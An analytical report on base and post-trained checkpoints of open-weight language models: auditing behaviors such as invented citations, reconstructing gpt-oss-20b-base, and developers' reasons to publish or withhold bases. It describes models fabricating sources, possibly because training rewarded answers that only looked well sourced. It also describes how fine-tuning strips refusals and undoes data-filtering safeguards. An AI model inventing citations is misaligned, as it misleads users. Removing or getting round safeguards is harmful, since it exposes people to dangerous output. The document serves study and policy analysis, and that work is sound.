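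The bases rarely cited anything, so their low figures do not show that they were less prone to inventing sources. Across all the prompts, only 5.3 percent of the OLMo 2 base's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3 percent for the finished model. A base often leaves out sources even when asked for them. An audit that compares the two kinds of model has to measure how often each attempts the behavior as well as how often it goes wrong.

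The result also depends on which base is tested. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including the base of Qwen2.5-72B. Asking for citations lowered the fabrication rate of the three original bases but raised the Qwen base's rate from 47.8 percent to 71.7 percent, much like a post-trained model's. The study doesn't explain the increase. Instruction data in Qwen's pretraining is a plausible cause, since smaller Qwen2.5 bases also answer questions like assistants. If so, an auditor who tested only this base could wrongly attribute the behavior to ordinary web text.

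Even with a good base for comparison, researchers can't establish why post-training has an effect. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most on questions about obscure works, where a model gains most by bluffing, but it didn't rise most there. The results fit the theory that training rewarded answers that merely looked well sourced, but they also fit a simpler one, that the models had learned to follow instructions and so produced citations when asked. Distinguishing the two would require training models with different rewards.

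The same approach would work for values. The community could ask both checkpoints about divorce or lending at interest, phrasing each question so that the base also answers, and see which positions appear only after post-training. Olmo 3 allows a finer comparison. Laubrock used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base alongside three models made from it, one trained for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one with RL applied directly to the base. A behavior that appears in only one of the three probably comes from that model's own training.

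Auditors can also look for clues in the weights. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to work out what data a model had been fine-tuned on when its developer had published both checkpoints but not the data. For a candidate document $x$, they calculated how the base's weights would change if it trained on that document, and preferred documents whose changes pointed from the base toward the final model:

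$$\max_{x}\; \nabla \ell(x;\theta_{\text{base}}) \cdot (\theta_{\text{final}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\nabla \ell$ stands for the change in weights that training on $x$ would produce. The full method chooses a set of documents whose combined effect on the weights is in the desired direction.

When sorting news articles into four groups, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for random documents and 88 percent for the true data. However, the method finds data with a similar effect, not the data itself. In the experiments with Llama models, the selected documents were hardly closer in meaning to the real ones than random documents. The fine-tuning was also much simpler than a modern developer's post-training. The community could not use this method to recover the answers about family life that a developer had written for its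 assistant, but it might one day get a rough idea of the subjects those answers covered.

### Approximating a missing base

OpenAI published no base for gpt-oss, so its users have no base weights to subtract from the released ones and no base model to compare with. The simplest substitute would leave the weights alone and adjust only the model's output probabilities. Yang (2026) tested how well this works in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, using model families whose bases are public. Post-trained models predict ordinary web text worse than their bases do. For the fully post-trained OLMo 2 7B, the loss was 0.354 higher per token, so it gave the actual next token about 30 percent less probability on average. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the gap was only 0.050, or about 5 percent less probability.

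Yang then corrected each model's raw score $z_v$ for every possible next token $v$:

$$p(v \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{z_v(x)}{T} + b_v\right)$$

The temperature $T$ makes the model more or less confident overall, and $b_v$ is a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. The bonuses and penalties alone recovered less than 10 percent of the lost accuracy in every pair. Adding the temperature recovered 36 percent in the best case and under 6 percent in several others. Post-training therefore does more than make a model overconfident or biased toward certain tokens, and undoing it probably requires changing the weights.

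Jack Morris, who also led the work on recovering training data, did change them. In August 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, he published gpt-oss-20b-base, a version of the smaller model that he had tuned to predict ordinary text again. According to VentureBeat (2025), he reasoned that most of what the model had learned in pretraining was still in its weights, so a small change might be enough to bring its old behavior back. He trained about 60 million of the model's 21 billion parameters, or 0.3 percent, on around 20,000 web documents. The training took four days on eight H200 GPUs:

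$$8 \times 4 \times 24 = 768 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million H100-hours for training the larger model and "almost 10x fewer" for the smaller one, or a little over 210,000. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, so H100-hours and H200-hours are roughly comparable. The reconstruction took less than 0.4 percent of the original run's GPU time and would cost about $1,500 at $2 per GPU-hour. Better software might lower that cost, since Morris had to work around tools that often crashed on this type of model.

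The resulting model continues text like a base model. In the examples on Morris's model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, it follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, about the president of Peru, the ounces in a pound and the largest desert, instead of answering. It turns "Hello!" into the start of a reader's comment on an article about the cannabis industry in Florida. Given the first line of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", it reproduces the next three lines almost exactly and then continues with invented ones.

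The model also reproduced memorized passages from three of the six books that Morris tried. This suggests that post-training had made the text harder to extract but had not deleted it. In addition, the model complied with requests that gpt-oss refuses, which is relevant to whether withholding a base makes a release safer.

The model kept some of its assistant behavior. It sometimes still answers like a polite chatbot when a prompt labels the speakers as a human and an assistant. This is weak evidence of leftover post-training, because a true base model can also act as an assistant when given such a prompt. Stronger evidence is that the model can still reason through a task in OpenAI's own chat format, though less well than before. Morris's web documents did not contain that format, so the ability comes from OpenAI's training.

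Morris told critics that he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error". In other words, he claims that his model gives roughly the same probabilities as OpenAI's hidden base, but with different weights. Outsiders can't measure the error without the original base for comparison. Some error is likely, if only because he trained on general web text, while OpenAI focused its pretraining data on science, coding and general knowledge and filtered out some harmful material.

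Researchers could estimate the error by reconstructing a base that is already public. They would start from the post-trained version, train it on web text in the same way, and calculate how much of the gap in prediction loss had closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{post}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{post}} - L_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $L$ is each model's loss on text that none of them has trained on. A value of 1 would mean that the reconstruction predicts text as well as the true base does, though its individual predictions could still differ. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to continue with instruction-tuned models such as Qwen's. Some of these have public bases, which would allow this test.

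### Where a reconstructed base can stand in for a true one

A reconstructed base is best suited to writing free text. A novelist who wants unpredictable continuations, or a researcher who studies what a model has memorized, needs the right kind of output and can tolerate some error. The samples from gpt-oss-20b-base are already good enough for much of this work. But estimating how common an opinion was in OpenAI's pretraining data would require more accuracy than anyone has shown.

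A reconstructed base is less certain to be useful for new post-training. The community could run its own SFT on it, and the model might be easier to change than the finished assistant because it no longer answers like one by default. But Morris left 99.7 percent of the weights as OpenAI had trained them, so OpenAI's judgments about marriage or money could still be present and come back once the community trained the model to hold conversations again. The elasticity theory also supports this concern, since 20,000 web documents are probably a small amount of data compared with OpenAI's post-training. Researchers could test this by adding a reconstructed base to the Olmo 3 comparison outlined above.

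A reconstructed base might also work in the transfer formula. The community would train the reconstruction, subtract its original weights from the trained ones, and add the difference to the original gpt-oss. The formula requires only a nearby model that learns well, and the subtraction removes the reconstruction's original weights. Wu and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues used the developers' own bases, so the size of any benefit from a reconstructed base is unknown.

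A reconstruction is useless for isolating the developer's post-training. If a parameter was 1.0 in the hidden base and 1.3 after post-training, Morris's training might have moved it to 1.29, or more likely left it at 1.3. Subtracting the reconstruction from the released model would then give 0.01 or 0, when the true difference is 0.3. The result reflects Morris's changes to the model rather than OpenAI's, so nobody could use it to look for OpenAI's training data or to give a new model the abilities that OpenAI's post-training added.

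Auditing mostly fails too, because the auditor would be comparing the assistant with an altered copy of itself. Suppose the reconstruction also invented citations. This behavior could come from pretraining, or from post-training that the web documents did not undo. If the reconstruction stopped inventing them, that might only mean that training on web text had made it ignore requests for sources. A reconstruction can suggest behaviors to investigate, but only the developer's own base can show whether post-training introduced them.

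## Why developers publish or withhold base checkpoints

Developers seldom explain why they withhold a base checkpoint. Microsoft gave safety as its reason for one model in a short forum reply. Observers also commonly cite competition, sales and low demand, but they infer these reasons from what developers do. Developers are more open about why they publish a base checkpoint, and usually name the uses they have in mind.

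### What developers have said

In *Base model*, a discussion on Phi-4's download page, a user called mrfakename asked whether Microsoft would release the base model. Someone from Microsoft replied that "safety guidelines" made a release difficult, because a model without post-training "can say unwanted things". Microsoft had no final plans at that point but was still trying to release it.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) also attributes the decision to safety concerns, citing Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan et al., 2024). But that report never discusses whether to release the base model. It says only that Microsoft carried out its safety alignment during post-training. The forum reply is therefore better evidence, although it is informal and may not reflect the company's full reasoning.

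The paper helps explain what Microsoft might consider unwanted. Before the team corrected the problem, Phi-4 almost never declined a question that it couldn't answer correctly. For example, it would make up a plausible answer when asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player. The team used post-training to make it decline such questions. Examples about safety or declining these questions made up about 1 percent of the preference pairs in the first round of DPO and 5 percent in the second.

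Other refusals came without a reason. The same user, mrfakename, asked about a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, in the discussion *base model* and was told that Microsoft had no plan to release its base. When ehartford asked the Chinese developer MiniMax for base weights in another discussion titled *base model*, the company answered that it had no such plan "at the moment" and closed the discussion.

The table lists these replies with the purposes that other developers gave when they published a base.

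| Developer | Model | Decision on the base | Reason or purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | Withheld | Safety guidelines |
| Microsoft | Phi-4-mini | Withheld | None |
| MiniMax | One of its open models | Withheld | None |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | Published | Full control over fine-tuning |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS, second base | Published | Post-training research without synthetic instruction data |
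| Mistral AI | Ministral 3 | Published | Custom post-training |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B | Published | Fine-tuning, research and experiments with examples in the prompt |

The purposes in the last four rows describe what users gain. What the developer gains is again a matter of inference.

### Safety (stated)

Developers train refusals mainly in post-training, so someone with a suitable prompt may get harmful text from a base model without further training. Base models can also behave erratically when making decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that agents running on GPT-4-Base, which had no instruction tuning or safety training, were much more unpredictable and more likely to escalate than agents running on the other models tested.

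The same paper notes that people can apparently return a safety-trained model to its base state quite easily. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned of a similar risk, that determined attackers could fine-tune the weights to get past refusals and OpenAI would have no way to revoke access.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how far such an attacker could get. They assumed the attacker was an expert who had at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They took a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model and trained it further with RL, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell almost to zero, while scores on general tests such as GPQA held up.

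Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. For biology, it trained the model to research questions with a web browser, using public datasets, expert-built material and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. The biology-trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one test and lower on the other three. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, but its improvement on professional-level challenges was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

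The study did not include a base checkpoint, but its results suggest that withholding one adds little protection against a skilled attacker. Most of the model's failures on the hacking challenges came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, and a base model would be even weaker at these. Someone planning serious harm would therefore usually do better by removing the refusals from the post-trained model.

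Withholding the base hinders people who can write a prompt but can't train a model, but only until someone publishes an uncensored version of the assistant. Wallace and colleagues cite several such versions of other models, and Morris published gpt-oss-20b-base within two weeks of OpenAI's release. Withholding the base also prevents an untuned model's offensive text from circulating under the developer's name. Microsoft's remark about "unwanted things" suggests this was at least part of its concern.

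The safety reason for withholding base checkpoints probably weakens as models become more capable, because dangerous tasks increasingly depend on using tools for long periods, an ability that comes largely from post-training. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues. That would be a reason to withhold the post-trained weights as well as the base.

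The safety reason for withholding base checkpoints would become stronger if developers found a way to make refusals survive fine-tuning. Attackers could then get around the protection by fine-tuning the base, which never received it. This is still hypothetical. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

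### What data filtering adds

A developer can also remove dangerous material before pretraining so that neither the base model nor the assistant learns it. OpenAI filtered the gpt-oss data for hazardous biological knowledge and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To measure the effect of that cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o4-mini that had its refusals removed and whose training data had not had the same reduction. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but the two models scored about the same, so halving the datasets had no clear effect.

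O'Brien and colleagues' strongest filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, or about 8 percent of the documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The models trained on filtered data did as well as one trained on unfiltered data on general tests but scored much lower on questions about biological threats.

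The researchers next attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with earlier post-training safeguards. The filtered models had not been formally instruction-tuned, so the result applies directly to weights much like a base checkpoint.

By the compute formula used earlier, however, this attack was cheap:

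$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations,}$$

or about 9 GPU-hours, which costs less than $20. The attacker in OpenAI's study could afford far more training, though gathering enough relevant text might be difficult. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieved documents.

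Even so, filtering weakens the case for withholding a base. If the dangerous knowledge is missing from both checkpoints, publishing the base gives an attacker little that the post-trained model would not. Filtering probably protects less as models become more capable, since a model that searches well can look up much of what it never learned. Filtering biology data also does not prevent insults or invented biographies, so it would not address Microsoft's concern about Phi-4.

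### Competition (inferred)

A published base gives rivals the result of an expensive pretraining run. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) point out in a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, a database of AI models' openness, that post-training costs far less, so many more organizations can afford it. For example, the guide lists DeepCogito's Cogito model as built on DeepSeek-V3-Base. At $2 per GPU-hour, training V3 would cost DeepSeek about $5.6 million, almost all of it for pretraining. A rival that builds on a published base can also overtake the original developer, as Prime Intellect overtook Zhipu in programming with INTELLECT-3.

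But withholding the base does not stop rivals from benefiting from the pretraining run, because they can train the post-trained model further. Nvidia built Llama Nemotron from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and Yuan Shi Technology built XBai-04 from Qwen3-32B, one of the two Qwen3 models whose bases Alibaba withheld. If the license allows it, a rival can also host the post-trained model unchanged and sell access to it.

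Withholding the base checkpoint may protect the developer's post-training better than its pretraining. Without the base, a rival cannot calculate how post-training changed the weights, so it cannot transfer those changes to a related model or search them for clues about the post-training data. Microsoft and MiniMax did not mention competition in their replies, so this motive remains a guess.

As models become more capable, each new pretraining run tends to cost more, which makes a published base more valuable to a rival. But the rival also has to spend more on RL before it can compete. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that the most important part of training agents is now the complex RL environments and the prompts that place agents in them, which developers can easily hide. On balance, the motive for withholding a base is likely to shift from protecting pretraining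 toward protecting post-training.

### Sales of services and customization (inferred)

A company that sells fine-tuning may prefer its customers to start from post-trained weights, because a customer with only a few thousand examples would probably be disappointed with a base checkpoint and might blame the company. Thinking Machines Lab appears to take this approach with Inkling.

Selling access to a hosted model also gives developers a reason to withhold the base checkpoint. According to Interconnects, demand is very high for Moonshot AI's and Zhipu's coding subscriptions, even though people can download the underlying models, because most would rather pay for a cheap service than run a model themselves. A base checkpoint does little to attract these subscribers, and a developer that releases one has to document it, review its safety and answer questions about it.

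Other companies have an incentive to publish base checkpoints. According to Interconnects, Nvidia is the one company with an obvious commercial reason to be open, because people who build on open models buy its GPUs. Customers who do their own post-training need more GPUs than those who only run an assistant, so Nvidia should benefit from published bases. Mistral AI has also published bases while selling AI services.

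As models become more capable, commercial developers will probably have fewer customers who need the base checkpoint, and so more reason to withhold it. Post-training becomes harder to reproduce, so fewer customers can do it themselves and more will want to adjust a finished model.

### Demand (inferred)

Far more people download assistants than large base models. The table shows one month's Hugging Face downloads, as listed by Moonshot AI on May 26, 2026, and by Qwen on August 23.

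| Model | Type | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Post-trained | 1,870,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Post-trained | 1,790,000 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | Post-trained | 1,380,000 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Post-trained | 823,000 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Post-trained | 156,000 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | Base | 9,900 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Base | 430,144 |

Kimi-K2-Instruct was downloaded 83 times as often as its base model, which accounted for only about 0.4 percent of downloads across the four K2 models. A developer with these figures could reasonably decide that releasing the next base was not worth the effort, although Moonshot AI has not given low demand as its reason.

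Qwen's download figure suggests that size explains much of the low demand for K2-Base. Qwen3.5-9B-Base takes up about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and fits on one GPU. A trillion-parameter model at the same precision takes up 2 terabytes, which would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The download figures come from different months and different developers, and comparing Qwen's base with the assistant of the same size would be a fairer test. But they do show that a base can attract hundreds of thousands of downloads when ordinary research groups can afford to train it.

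Downloads are also a poor measure of a base model's importance. A company that runs an assistant may download the model again for each new server, and automated systems add to the count. A team that builds on a base model may download it only once, and thousands of people may then use the result. The gap is smaller in Hugging Face likes, where K2-Instruct had about 2,360 and K2-Base had 302, a ratio of about 8 to 1.

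Low demand also doesn't explain some decisions. Qwen3-32B takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, so many groups could have used its base, but Alibaba withheld it. However, low demand is likely to become a stronger reason to withhold the bases of flagship models, because fewer groups can use them as the models get larger and post-training gets more expensive.

### Research, derivatives and reputation

Developers who publish a base often say they want to support research. Plečko and colleagues, for example, tested models on real statistics about the American population, such as how common diabetes is among people of a given age and sex. To learn whether instruction tuning changed the results, they compared base and tuned models on 94 tasks. Tuning made little difference overall, helping some models and hurting others. They had to leave Phi-4 out of the comparison because it was the only one of the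 six models without a public base.

This reason to publish becomes stronger as models improve. The more a developer changes a model in post-training, the more researchers need the base checkpoint to work out where a behavior came from.

Other organizations can also build their own models on a published base. The list from Blankvoort and Dingemanse, updated in August 2026, includes at least 15 assistants that other organizations built on Meta's Llama bases. One of them, WizardLM, came from Microsoft and Peking University, so Microsoft has benefited from another company's published base. Meta presumably benefits too, because software and research that outsiders develop for Llama also work with Meta's own models.

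Most of these assistants are built on older bases with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Today's largest bases will probably lead to fewer derivatives because few groups can train them further, so this reason to publish is weaker for those models. Downloads of Qwen3.5-9B-Base suggest that it still holds for small models.

Reputation is another inferred motive. Interconnects argues that a single good open model can win a company users and attention without a marketing campaign or contracts with large customers. A strong assistant can do this without a published base. Publishing the base mainly impresses researchers and engineers, a small group whose opinions can matter to a company that wants to hire them or become a standard platform. As the public increasingly judges open models by their performance as assistants and agents, a base probably adds less to a developer's reputation.

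### Do openness standards require a base?

A developer might also publish a base to qualify as open, but it has little reason to do so under the main standards. The European Open Source AI Index comes closest to requiring one. It records 14 aspects of each model, with separate entries for the base weights and the weights that users interact with. If this distinction does not apply, the base entry repeats the user entry.

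A developer can get credit for releasing base weights without releasing them. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* page lists OpenAI's base weights as available, but the link leads to the post-trained model. The site's guide lists the base of gpt-oss as "unspecified". The index's *Phi* page treats Phi-4 as the base of Phi-4-reasoning and lists its weights as available. Phi-4 may well be the model that Phi-4-reasoning started from, but it had already gone through SFT and two rounds of DPO. Both entries would mislead a group looking for weights from before assistant training.

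The Open Source AI Definition, published by the Open Source Initiative, requires developers to release a system's parameters. It lists checkpoints from intermediate stages of training only as an example of what the release might include. The Model Openness Framework, which sorts releases into three classes by their contents, also covers parameters but does not appear to treat a base checkpoint as a separate requirement.

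The EU AI Act likewise does not require developers to release a base checkpoint. It exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the parameters, including the weights, and information about the model's architecture and use. Developers can meet these conditions by releasing only the post-trained model. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The strongest models are the most likely to cross that threshold, so their developers have even less legal incentive to be open.
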